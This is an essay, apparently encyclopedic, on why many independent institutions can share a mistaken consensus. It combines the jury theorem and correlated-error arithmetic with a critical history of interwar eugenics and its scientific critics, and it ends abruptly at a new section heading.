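# Mistaken consensus that persisted across many independent institutions

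## Why many separate institutions are expected to catch a mistake

In the late 1920s nearly 400 American colleges and universities, including Harvard and Columbia, taught eugenics as a science, by Washington State Magazine's count. Eugenics was a programme for improving the human population by controlling who had children, and much of what it taught about heredity was wrong. Nobody ordered the colleges to teach it. At Washington State College the zoology department had one course on heredity until 1920, when it split the course into Genetics and Eugenics. Campaigners pushed for eugenics courses, but they could only persuade colleges to offer them. The American Eugenics Society had a committee on formal education, according to Selden's *Eugenics Popularization*, and a committee of the National Education Association sponsored programmes to help college teachers work eugenics into their courses.

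Similar mistakes have persisted in other fields. For about thirty years biologists in several countries gave the human chromosome count as 48 instead of 46. Doctors blamed peptic ulcers on acid and overlooked a bacterium, most American geologists rejected continental drift, and between the world wars governments of opposed parties defended a gold standard that made the Depression worse. In each case many institutions were free to reach a different answer, but for a long time most didn't. This is puzzling, because there is an old and respectable argument that many free institutions should catch a mistake a single authority would miss.

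### Consensus, pluralism and two kinds of independence

Consensus here means agreement among most, but not necessarily all, of those regarded as competent on a question, strong enough that teaching and policy treat it as settled. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes uses a stricter definition in *Why Trust Science?* (2019), which examines five cases that sceptics hold against science, including eugenics and continental drift. According to Kuykendall's review, *Naomi Oreskes, Why trust science?* (2022), she concludes that when scientists seemed to agree on something false, there was usually well-informed dissent, and therefore no actual consensus. Such dissent is a useful warning sign, but a definition that requires its absence comes close to guaranteeing that a consensus is never wrong. That definition would also have been little help to a student in 1928 whose teacher and textbook said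 the same thing.

Institutional pluralism means that many institutions reach their own conclusions and none can command the others. American colleges in the 1920s met this definition, but universities that get their syllabus from one ministry do not, no matter how many there are.

People often call such institutions "independent", which can mean two things. Institutions are organisationally independent if they have separate ownership, funding and authority. They are statistically independent if one being wrong makes it no more likely that another is wrong. Institutions with entirely separate ownership, funding and authority can still have almost no statistical independence.

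Suppose five newspapers with different owners and editors all print the same news agency's report of how many people died in an earthquake, and that such reports are wrong one time in ten. If each paper had sent its own reporter, and the reporters' mistakes were independent, the chance of all five being wrong would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Because they all used the agency's report, the chance is one in ten. Someone who reads all five papers learns no more about the earthquake than someone who reads one, and couldn't tell from the ownership records that the papers shared a source.

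The papers' mistakes are correlated errors, meaning that they fall on the same questions more often than they would if they were statistically independent. The agency is their common cause. A common cause acts on several institutions at once and pushes them towards the same answer, as a shared source, training or assumption can. It need not be a source of information. Kuykendall imagines a scientific consensus, backed by apparently good evidence, that second-hand smoke does not raise the risk of cancer, when every researcher on the subject works for a tobacco company. The agreement would be suspect until someone with other funding confirmed it. Having twenty employers instead of one would hardly help, since all twenty would want the same result.

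Errors can also coincide without a common cause. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), points out that a consensus may form because several unrelated biases in a community happen to push in the same direction. This kind of error is probably harder to detect because there is no shared source to find.

### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on many institutions is seldom set out in full. It needs at least four premises:

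1. The institutions decide separately.
2. Separate inquirers seldom make the same mistake.
3. Rivals gain by exposing one another's errors.
4. Inquirers drop errors once someone has exposed them.

If all four hold, errors that every institution shares should be rare, and those that do arise should be short-lived. Premises 1 and 2 are the grounds for "rare", and premises 3 and 4 are the grounds for "short-lived". The newspapers show how easily someone can slide from premise 1 to premise 2. Anyone can check premise 1 by looking at who owns, funds and governs what. Premise 2 is a claim about where beliefs come from, and it may be false even where premise 1 is plainly true. (It also has a mathematical relative, the jury theorem, which concerns the accuracy of majority votes.)

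Philosophers have mostly defended the half of the argument that concerns criticism. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that because human faculties are fallible, only open discussion can assure people that their beliefs are justified, or correct the partial view they get from a single standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) notes that Mill meant this to apply to any kind of truth claim, including moral and political ones. Mill also described the problem with premise 2, a common cause, without using that term. He observed that most people who doubt their own judgment rely on "the world", by which they mean their own party, church or class, and that the causes that make someone a Churchman in London would have made the same person a Buddhist in Peking.

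Karl Popper applied the argument to science in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He argued that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" (the passage is reprinted in *Popper on scientific objectivity*, 2016), rather than from individual scientists trying hard to be objective. Even if a scientist is completely convinced of a theory, competitors will take that conviction as a challenge. On this view, the institutions produce individual scientists' impartiality rather than depend on it. *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) concludes that objectivity calls for journals, seminars and conferences, experiments designed to be decisive, and more than one theory under consideration.

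Popper's version has a limit that Mill's lacks. Popper thought scientists avoid talking past one another because they accept experience as the impartial arbiter. By experience he meant observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat, and he expressly excluded "private" aesthetic or religious experience. No experiment alone can settle what is fair or whose interests count, so a rival who wants to expose an error about these questions has less evidence to use. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore strongest for matters like the number of human chromosomes, and it is an open question how much of their strength carries over to ethics.

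Oreskes gives the modern form of the argument. She holds that there is no single scientific method that could justify trust in science, and that scientific claims earn trust through the social process by which scientists vet them. Organisers of an earlier talk had given her the title "Why Trust Scientists?", but she told Radsken, in *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, that she later decided this was the wrong question because trust should rest on the process. She does not extend that trust to every community of scientists. Miller reproduces her checklist, which includes whether members bring different perspectives and values, whether they have tried different methods, and whether dissenters have had a real hearing. These criteria largely concern whether premises 2, 3 and 4 are true of the community, which cannot be determined by counting its universities.

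### How far rivals really check one another

Premise 3 is that competition rewards criticism. The philosopher of biology David Hull made a strong version of this claim in 1988, arguing that the reward system is enough to keep research reports honest because scientists' grants, collaborations and prizes depend on their reputations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the incentive works only if someone is likely to detect the fault. Scientists check some results by repeating them and take many others on trust. Andrew Wakefield claimed a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism in 1998, and by the encyclopedia's account the debunking took twelve years. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, stresses another feature of the reward system, the priority rule, under which credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. This rule encourages researchers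 to spread out over different problems and approaches, which supports premise 2, but it gives them less reason to spend a year repeating a colleague's experiment.

An episode from physics shows what can happen instead. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing on far more energy to a metal wire than anyone thought possible. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi recalled in *The Republic of Science* that he asked physicists about the experiments. They could find no fault in them, but they didn't believe the result or think it worth the trouble of repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring it. He may have been right, but no authority had told them to ignore Rayleigh. Each physicist separately dismissed the result for the same reason, and they would presumably have dismissed a surprising result that was correct in the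 same way.

Polanyi, a leading defender of pluralism in science, compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers get nowhere if each takes a pile of pieces into a separate room, and if they take orders from one director, they can do no better than the director. They work fastest when they can all see one another and respond to each new piece as it goes in. Yet the same essay explains how people without a common superior come to think alike. No scientist can judge more than a fraction of science, but each can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements produce uniform standards "all the way from astronomy to medicine". Scientific opinion then governs appointments, journals, textbooks and school teaching. Polanyi admitted that it may sometimes be mistaken and may suppress original work for a time, but he thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks.

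This puts two of the argument's four premises in tension. Premise 3 needs institutions to watch one another closely, since nobody can expose an error they have never heard of, but premise 2 is most likely to hold when they don't. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this trade-off with mathematical models of research communities, which are described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A community in which each researcher hears only from two neighbours in a ring takes longer to agree than one in which everyone hears from everyone, but it is more likely to agree on the correct hypothesis. The fully connected community has a real chance of settling permanently on the wrong one. However, the result is fragile. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that this risk falls almost to zero with more researchers or a bigger difference between the hypotheses. The danger therefore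 seems limited to small fields and close questions, and it is no general reason for institutions to stop reading each other's work.

Premise 4 can fail even when criticism is plentiful. The philosopher Helen Longino lists four things a community needs before its criticism counts for much: places to voice it, public standards to argue from, a rough equality of intellectual authority, and uptake, meaning that beliefs change over time in response to criticism. A university that hosts a debate every year but never changes its syllabus may lack uptake. From outside, it would look much like a healthy community, and observers could tell the two apart only by checking which beliefs people had given up.

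### Prevention, containment and correction

Arguments about pluralism often go wrong because people have different benefits in mind. Pluralism might have three benefits, which don't all depend on the same premises.

Prevention means stopping a shared error from arising. It depends on premises 1 and 2, but almost entirely on premise 2. Critics and rivals play no part in it, because once there is a shared error for them to expose, prevention has already failed. This is the most ambitious hope and also the most vulnerable, since one common cause that reaches every institution is enough to defeat it.

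Containment means limiting where an error does harm. It requires institutions to act separately as well as decide separately, which is a stronger form of premise 1, and it requires premise 2 to hold at least enough that some of them reach different decisions. It does not require premise 3 or 4, because a hospital that never takes up a bad treatment spares its own patients even if it convinces nobody else. Miller discusses a possible example from early 2020. The experts advising the British government agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the United Kingdom, and the government went along with them. Two House of Commons committees later criticised this as a degree of groupthink, and said that the country should have been more open to what others were doing, such as earlier lockdowns and border controls. Miller grants that the committees had the benefit of hindsight,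 but if they were right, the mistake was a national one, and people elsewhere lived under different policies. Containment also requires the harm to stay with the institution that made the decision, which none of the four premises ensures, so it fails when one institution's action affects everybody.

Correction means keeping the ability to end an error. It needs premises 3 and 4, and from premise 1 it needs only that somebody can pursue an unpopular idea without asking permission. It does not need premise 2, because every institution can start out wrong as long as one of them can later discover this and the others will listen. Mill's defence of free discussion rests mainly on correction. He thought human judgment is worth relying on because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience together. The weakness is that correction can come too late. Charles Sanders Peirce,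 the American pragmatist, described truth as the opinion that all who investigate are fated to agree on in the end, but he did not say when that would be. A later change of mind among geneticists or legislators made little difference to someone whom a state had sterilised in 1930.

The distinction between preventing mistakes and correcting them matters for interpreting the historical cases. Biologists accepted a wrong chromosome count for thirty years before they replaced it with the right one. They failed to prevent the mistake but did slowly correct it, so the case doesn't count simply for or against pluralism.

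People now make the same argument about the companies that build advanced AI systems, expecting that if one developer gets a moral or philosophical question wrong, its competitors will not. How reassuring this is depends on whether the developers' mistakes are statistically independent, and on whether people hope to prevent mistakes, contain them or correct them.

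## How much agreement is worth when errors are correlated

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785, shows how much statistical independence can achieve. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, where one of the answers is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Competence: every member has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
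2. Independence: the members' errors are statistically independent.

If both conditions hold, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority (comparing only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The members' judgments behave like tosses of a coin that slightly favours heads, which may land mostly tails in a few tosses but almost never in a million. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. Their majority would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions.

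Institutions seldom vote on what is true, but someone who believes whatever most universities teach is in effect applying majority rule to them. The theorem also applies only if a correct answer exists before the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), that answer can be moral or factual, as long as something other than the vote makes it correct.

If five national health institutes each judge correctly 70% of the time whether a new treatment works, and their errors are independent, then at least three of them are right 83.7% of the time (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵). All five are wrong 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), or on about one treatment in 400.

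### The same institutes with a shared test

Now suppose that all five institutes use the same laboratory test, and that it gives false readings for one class of treatments. The test works well on 80% of treatments, and each institute is right about these with probability 0.8. The other 20% are misleading questions, where the available evidence or framing makes a competent inquirer more likely to be wrong than right. Each institute is right about these with probability 0.3. Overall, each institute is still right 70% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7.

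The majority is now right on 94.2% of ordinary questions but only 16.3% of misleading ones, or 78.6% of questions overall. All five are wrong on 3.4% of questions, 14 times as often as before, and 99% of these unanimous errors are on misleading questions. The change would not show up in any institute's overall accuracy.

| Number of institutes | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right with the shared test |
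|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 80.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

With the shared test, the majority's accuracy peaks at thirteen institutes and then falls slightly. Each additional institute makes the majority more likely to be right on ordinary questions but also more likely to be wrong on misleading ones. By about thirteen, the majority is already right on nearly all the ordinary questions, so adding more institutes gains little. As more join, its accuracy settles at 80%, the share of questions that are not misleading.

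A larger group is, however, more likely to include an institute with the right answer. On a misleading question, at least one of five institutes is right 83% of the time, and at least one of thirteen 99% of the time. Having more institutes does little to prevent a majority error here, but it makes the error more likely to be corrected, as long as the others can recognise which dissenter is right.

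### Correlation without communication

The five institutes never spoke to one another, but their errors were correlated because they had a common cause, like those of the newspapers that relied on one agency. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a panel of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. Their errors would also be correlated if they all interpreted the figures with the same mistaken theory, or even if the weather gave them all a headache.

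The correlation between errors is nearly always positive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if one economist turns out to be wrong, this is some evidence that the figures they both used misled them, which makes it more likely that the next economist is wrong too. Communication can add to the correlation, as in an information cascade, where each newcomer copies earlier choices and disregards private evidence. But banning communication would not remove the correlation that comes from using the same figures.

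Giving each institution different evidence helps less when the pieces of evidence are correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) derived the correlation between two judges from five quantities, including the number of cues available, how heavily the judges weight them and how strongly the cues correlate with each other. The correlation among the cues was central. Two doctors who look at different symptoms will still tend to agree if those symptoms usually occur together, and both will misdiagnose a patient whose symptoms all point to the wrong disease.

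### The effective number

To see how strongly the institutes' errors are correlated, consider two of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. With the shared test, both are wrong 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 13% of the time. If they always made the same errors, both would be wrong 30% of the time. The correlation, written ρ, is the distance they have moved from the first of these figures towards the last:

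ρ = (0.13 − 0.09) / (0.30 − 0.09) = 0.04 / 0.21 ≈ 0.19

This correlation is so modest that someone comparing two institutes' records would need roughly a hundred shared questions to be reasonably sure it wasn't zero.

It is nevertheless enough to make many opinions worth only a few. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". The effective number is how many statistically independent opinions a group of correlated opinions is worth. For n equally accurate institutions with the same correlation between every pair, it is

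n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the effective number of institutes from how much the share that are right varies from question to question. If the errors of n institutes are independent, this share has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is each institute's accuracy, so adding institutes makes it steadier. A correlation of ρ between each pair of institutes' errors multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each institute's errors partly repeat those of the n − 1 others. The effective number is the number of independent institutes whose share would have the same variance.

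In words, the formula divides the number of opinions by one plus the total overlap that each opinion has with all the others. If there is no overlap, n opinions count as n. If every opinion duplicates the rest, they count as one. The five institutes count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.19), or about 2.8. As more join, the overlap grows almost in step with the number of opinions, so the result levels off at 1/ρ, which is 5.25 here. An infinite number of institutes using this test would be worth about as much as five that made independent errors. (Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine AI models and found that they counted as about two.)

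*Odds Law* (2026) points out that the formula matches how tightly the vote share clusters, which is different from how often the majority is right. For five institutes, the two measures agree well. Their majority is right 78.6% of the time in the example, close to the 78.4% for three independent institutes. For an unlimited number, the formula is too generous. It equates them with five independent institutes, which have a correct majority 83.7% of the time, but an infinite number sharing the faulty test reach only 80%.

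The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the majority's accuracy has a limit below 100%. Suppose that each institute is right with probability 0.95 on 39% of questions and 0.54 on the rest. Average accuracy is still 70% and the correlation is still 0.19, but each institute is now more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so the majority of a large enough group would almost always be right. The share of questions on which institutes are more likely to be wrong than right limits how accurate a large group's majority can be. A measured correlation may be a sign of such questions, but it can also arise because some questions are harder than others.

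### What unanimity is worth

People usually find unanimous agreement more convincing than a bare majority. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that a panel whose members are all wrong looks the same as one whose members are all right. The observer has to judge from how often each occurs. A unanimous verdict from the five institutes is right 98.6% of the time with independent errors but 88.6% of the time with the shared test, so the chance that it is wrong rises from about 1 in 70 to about 1 in 9.

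Another institute's agreement also adds much less evidence when errors are correlated. If a sixth independent institute agrees with the first five, the odds that they are right rise from 69:1 to 161:1. With the shared test, the odds rise only from 7.8:1 to 8.9:1.

If the common cause of error is stronger, additional agreement can even count against the verdict. Suppose each institute was right only one time in ten on misleading questions. A unanimous verdict would then be right 73% of the time with three institutes, but just under half the time with twelve. Twelve institutes that are each right 80% of the time on ordinary questions seldom all get the answer right, so when they do all agree, something has quite likely misled them all. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar result for committees that approve or reject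 proposals. If members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality.

This suggests that too little disagreement is a warning sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent about 61% of the time. The five institutes would be unanimous on 17% of questions if their errors were independent, compared with 30% when they share the test. But Sasahara and colleagues add that easy questions and unequal accuracies also reduce dissent, so an observer has to allow for both before inferring a common cause. Most people probably don't consider a common cause at all. The same paper cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

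### What the theorem can still promise

Voting theorists have long known that independence is the weak assumption, and several have tried to do without it. The best-known early attempt is Krishna Ladha's work in the 1990s. As Dietrich and Spiekermann summarise it, Ladha showed that shared information and other common causes typically correlate votes even when jurors do not influence one another, then proved jury theorems that allow for this. One theorem assumes only that voters are interchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes depends on how many voters are right and not on which ones, and that their accuracy varies across questions in one of a few well-behaved ways. The majority is then at least as likely to be right as a single voter. This result supports consulting many institutions, but it is much weaker than Condorcet's promise of near-certainty.

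In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2002), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List explained why adding jurors who share the same evidence doesn't make a correct majority nearly certain. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime, and every juror finds it damning. More jurors would interpret the evidence better, but they couldn't stop it from being misleading. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority therefore tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The classical theorem would still apply if each new juror brought an independent item of evidence. Laboratories that run their own experiments come closest to this, but hidden common causes can remain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If several chemists test the same liquid for a molecule, for example,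 the liquid's acidity might spoil every test.

Dietrich and Spiekermann extended this from shared evidence to common causes of every kind. They assume that votes are independent given the whole problem, rather than given only the correct answer. The problem includes the evidence everyone has seen, the theories everyone holds and even the weather. Once all of this is fixed, knowing that one institute erred doesn't help predict whether another did. In the running example, the institutes' errors are independent among ordinary questions and among misleading ones. They are correlated only when both kinds are considered together without knowing which is which.

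This restores independence but makes Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, implausible. Economists may well be right about recessions more often than not, but we shouldn't assume that they were likely to be right about the 2009 recession, given the figures and theories they had. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters' accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Under these assumptions, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones. As groups grow, their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be right or wrong.

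The running example violates the assumption about competence, because accuracy is 0.3 on a fifth of questions and never 0.7. That is why the majority could get worse as institutes were added beyond the thirteenth. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a more extreme case, in which voters are right 99% of the time on half the questions and 49% of the time on the other, harder half. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only about 50% of the time, because it is almost sure to get every hard question wrong. Whether consulting many institutions is better than consulting one therefore depends on how their accuracy varies between questions as well as on their average accuracy.

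Their version of the theorem also changes the case for letting institutions exchange evidence. On Condorcet's assumptions, discussion is dangerous because it makes errors less independent. Their version treats discussion as one of the circumstances of the problem and judges it by whether it makes people more accurate. Discussion can do harm by spreading misleading evidence, but it can also turn a misleading question into an easy one. Suppose one of the five institutes discovered the fault in the test for half the affected treatments and convinced the others, so that all five became as accurate on that half as on ordinary treatments. Their majority would then be right 86.4% of the time instead of 78.6%, a bigger improvement than any number of new institutes using the old test could bring.

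## Interwar eugenics: who agreed, on what, and who objected

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. By the 1920s it covered three layers of belief, and someone could accept one while rejecting another.

The factual part of the consensus was hereditarianism, the belief that differences in intelligence, conduct and social position are mainly inherited. Most eugenicists also believed that the population was getting worse because people with poor heredity were having the most children. Their boldest claims concerned "feeblemindedness", a loose label for anyone whom doctors or officials thought mentally deficient. Many believed that a single faulty gene caused it, but only in people who inherited a copy from each parent. On this theory, two normal parents who each carried one faulty copy would have a feebleminded child about one time in four. Charles Davenport,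 the biologist who ran the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, attributed much of human behaviour to single genes. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) reports that in 1919 he even explained the love of the sea in naval officers' families this way.

The value layer was the belief that the state may improve the population's heredity by influencing or deciding who has children. No study of inheritance could establish this. The policy layer concerned what the state should do. Negative eugenics meant stopping people judged unfit from having children, chiefly by sterilising them or confining them in institutions (segregation). Eugenicists also wanted tax relief for middle-class parents, and in the United States they campaigned to restrict immigration.

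Writers often went from facts to policy without mentioning the value judgments that connected them. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, whose textbook *Mendelism* (1905) ended with a section on eugenics. "Education is to man what manure is to the pea," Punnett wrote, meaning that it improves the individual but not the offspring. He concluded that permanent progress is a matter of breeding. A reader could accept all of this and still deny that a government should decide who has children.

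### How far eugenics spread

By 1928 eugenics was a topic in 376 American college courses, which about 20,000 students took, according to Selden. That was only about one in fifty of the roughly one million American college students at the time. School textbooks reached far more people, and Selden reports that most high-school science texts published between 1914 and 1948 presented eugenics as legitimate science. The Dewey Decimal library classification first listed eugenics in 1911 as a biological science near genetics, and it stayed there until the 1950s, according to Paul's *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics* (2016).

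*When Harvard Said No to Eugenics* (Lombardo, 2014) reports that 26 American states passed eugenic sterilisation laws between 1907 and 1927. In May 1927, in *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court upheld one of them, a 1924 Virginia law that allowed the state to forcibly sterilise people in institutions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the court that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." About two-thirds of the states eventually had a eugenic sterilisation law.

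The eugenics movement held international congresses in London in 1912 and in New York in 1921 and 1932. Arthur Balfour, a former British prime minister, welcomed the London delegates, and Punnett told them that feeblemindedness followed Mendel's laws and that segregation could eliminate it. Denmark passed a sterilisation law in 1929, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1934. According to History Reclaimed, a website run by British historians, thousands of people were forcibly sterilised in Scandinavia. Hitler's government introduced compulsory sterilisation in July 1933 with the support of German geneticists.

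Supporters came from the left as well as the right. The historian Diane Paul argued this in a 1984 article, "Eugenics and the Left". McOuat (2013), in *Revisiting Eugenics and the Left*, summarises her as arguing that progressives, socialists and liberals saw eugenics as planned social improvement by the state. Freeden (1979), in *Eugenics and Progressive Thought*, had reached a similar conclusion about British liberals and moderate socialists, but thought eugenics was a minor body of thought that never gained much influence. Sidney Webb, a leading Fabian socialist, and Harold Laski, later chairman of the Labour Party, both wrote in favour of eugenics in 1910. In Germany, Alfred Grotjahn, a Social Democratic member of parliament and professor of social hygiene, advocated it well before the Nazis came to power.

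Soviet biologists had a eugenics society in the 1920s, and some of its members wanted to replace the "bourgeois" eugenics of the West with a proletarian kind. Krementsov (2018), in *Rebirth*, a chapter of *With and Without Galton*, quotes the geneticist Alexander Serebrovskii, who declared in January 1926 that every class must create its own eugenics. A reviewer in *Pravda* praised a Russian book of 1866 because its author had not assumed that aristocrats and intellectuals had the best heredity, and had looked to the lower classes to prevent degeneration. The legal code the Soviet government adopted in 1926 required couples to tell each other about any venereal, mental or tubercular disease before registering a marriage, but its drafters did not propose sterilisation or segregation.

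Rivalry between parties and political systems therefore did little to test the values behind eugenics. Several socialists embarrassed conservatives by showing that they had mistaken privilege for good genes. But this argument was about who had good heredity, and both sides could go on believing that the state should encourage such people to have more children.

Countries differed much more about policy. Under Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, the authorities could confine people labelled feebleminded indefinitely but not sterilise them. The same diagnosis could lead to sterilisation in Virginia and to years in an institution in England. Separate legislatures partly contained the harm by sparing many people surgery, though those people could still be confined.

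### Pearson's attack on Davenport

The fiercest early attack on American eugenics came from other eugenicists. Karl Pearson, Galton's protégé, was Professor of Eugenics at University College London and headed its Galton Laboratory. As a biometrician, he studied heredity by measuring large numbers of relatives and calculating how closely they resembled each other. Davenport was a Mendelian, who explained inheritance by separate factors, later called genes, that pass unchanged from parent to child. The two schools had been quarrelling for years. Davenport had helped edit Pearson's journal *Biometrika* but resigned after the two men fell out. Davenport's funding came from the Harriman railway fortune and the Carnegie Institution of Washington, so neither man depended on the other for funds or a post.

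In 1913 Pearson's colleague David Heron published *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, a 62-page criticism of Davenport's studies of feeblemindedness. He found that the Eugenics Record Office had told its field-workers to "make a special search" for relatives the theory required to exist. The tables contradicted one another, listing some people both as having died early and as married with twelve children.

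Heron's most damaging point was that the data contradicted the theory's simplest prediction. If a person is feebleminded only when both copies of the gene are faulty, two feebleminded parents have no sound copy to pass on, and all their children should be feebleminded. In one set of cases Heron found 10 exceptions out of 112, and in another 15 out of 22. He also attacked Davenport's advice that "weakness should marry strength". On Davenport's own theory, the children of such a marriage would all seem normal but carry a faulty copy, so following the advice would hide the defect for generations without removing it.

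Two more papers followed in 1914. *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* (Pearson and Jaederhølm, 1914) used mental tests to argue that ability varies continuously, with no natural break between normal and defective people. This would be hard to reconcile with a single gene that a person either has or lacks. Davenport had already replied to earlier criticism in *Science* in November 1913, and in 1914 the Eugenics Record Office published a longer answer, Davenport and Rosanoff's *Reply to the criticism of recent American work*.

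As premise 3 predicts, a rival with separate funding, a different method and a personal grudge looked for errors and published them. Spencer and Paul (1998), in *The failure of a scientific critique*, conclude that Heron and Pearson identified most of the mistakes for which Davenport and his ally Henry Goddard are now notorious. Yet the criticism had little effect. Davenport went on to publish family trees that supposedly showed the inheritance of pellagra, a disease caused by poor diet, and then his study of naval officers. Premise 4, that inquirers drop errors once someone has exposed them, failed here. One reason may be that Heron belonged to a school that had long distrusted Mendelism, so Mendelians could dismiss his paper as part of an old quarrel.

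Heron wrote to protect eugenics, so most of it would have survived even if his criticisms had been fully accepted. He and Pearson feared that careless work would "cripple the progress of eugenics", and Heron described himself as one of those with the highest hopes for the new science. In his second paper of 1914, the third in the *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* series, Pearson argued that because mental ability was continuous, with no natural dividing line, experts needed an agreed standard of "social inefficiency" for deciding whom to segregate. Davenport and Pearson disagreed about how to identify the people to confine, but neither had any reason to ask whether the state should confine them.

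In 1910 Montague Crackanthorpe, a barrister, used his address as president of the Eugenics Education Society in London to make peace between the two rival schools of thought on heredity. He said it would be a great pity if either told the other that it wasn't needed, since eugenics "requires the services of both". The Society had been founded in 1907 to spread eugenic ideas and influence legislation, and it had more than a thousand members by 1914. Its aims depended little on which school was right about the mechanism of heredity, as long as both agreed that heredity was what mattered.

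### Critics of the science

Other critics went further than Heron and questioned hereditarianism itself. Franz Boas, an anthropologist at Columbia University, wrote in 1916 that eugenicists should begin by finding out which traits are inherited. He complained that they had instead turned "nature not nurture" into a dogma. They assumed that a trait was inherited and then argued about the pattern of inheritance.

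Herbert Spencer Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, explained in 1924 why the pattern could not be as simple as Davenport thought. Many genes affect each trait, and the same set of genes can produce very different results in different conditions. Jennings wrote that the idea of a separate gene for each characteristic was dead, and he thought well-informed geneticists had given it up ten or fifteen years earlier. His article grew out of evidence he had prepared for a congressional committee on immigration. He was answering Harry Laughlin, Davenport's deputy, who had told the committee that southern and eastern Europeans were genetically inferior.

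In 1925 Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading American geneticist of the day, argued that nobody could show that one gene caused feeblemindedness until someone defined the condition and found the physical defects that produced it. Family histories of crime and drunkenness proved little, because members of a family share their living conditions as well as their genes. Morgan thought social reform might deal with part of the problem faster than breeding could, and that students of heredity should recommend it while they knew so little about the causes of mental differences.

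Several critics from outside genetics found faults in the statistics. Laughlin had compared each nationality's share of the prison population with its share of the general population, and concluded that some nationalities had more hereditary criminals than others. Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out in 1924 that Laughlin's prison figures came from 1921 but his population figures came from the 1910 census, which left out immigrants who had arrived in between. Laughlin had also not accounted for prisoners and recent immigrants both being disproportionately men. The journalist Walter Lippmann examined a claim that recent immigrants did badly on the army's intelligence tests because their heredity was worse, and found that scores were more closely related to years of schooling.

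In 1936, a committee of neurologists under Abraham Myerson gave the most comprehensive verdict on the case for eugenic sterilisation. It concluded that much of the existing research on inherited mental illness was "entirely invalid" and of only historical interest, naming Davenport's group in particular.

These criticisms look overwhelming when listed together, but people at the time did not encounter them that way. Allen, who collected most of them, stresses that critics published little before 1925, and mostly in academic journals. Others kept their doubts private. Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because he thought it was claiming more than it could justify, but he explained this only in a letter to Davenport, so outsiders could easily have mistaken his silence for agreement. In 1923 the president of the Carnegie Institution asked Morgan and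 other geneticists about the quality of the research at Cold Spring Harbor. They told him that most of it was second or third rate, yet the institution kept funding the Eugenics Record Office for another sixteen years.

Eugenicists also sometimes accepted a criticism in principle and then ignored it. Leonard Darwin, Charles Darwin's son and Crackanthorpe's successor as president of the Eugenics Education Society, warned his colleagues in 1916 not to give the impression that they cared nothing for people's surroundings. In a 1928 article on crime, Davenport granted that both heredity and environment probably play some part in every case, but devoted the rest of the article to hereditary criminals. He had conceded the critics' main point without changing his conclusions, which is the kind of failure Longino's requirement of uptake is meant to detect.

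### Oxford and Cambridge

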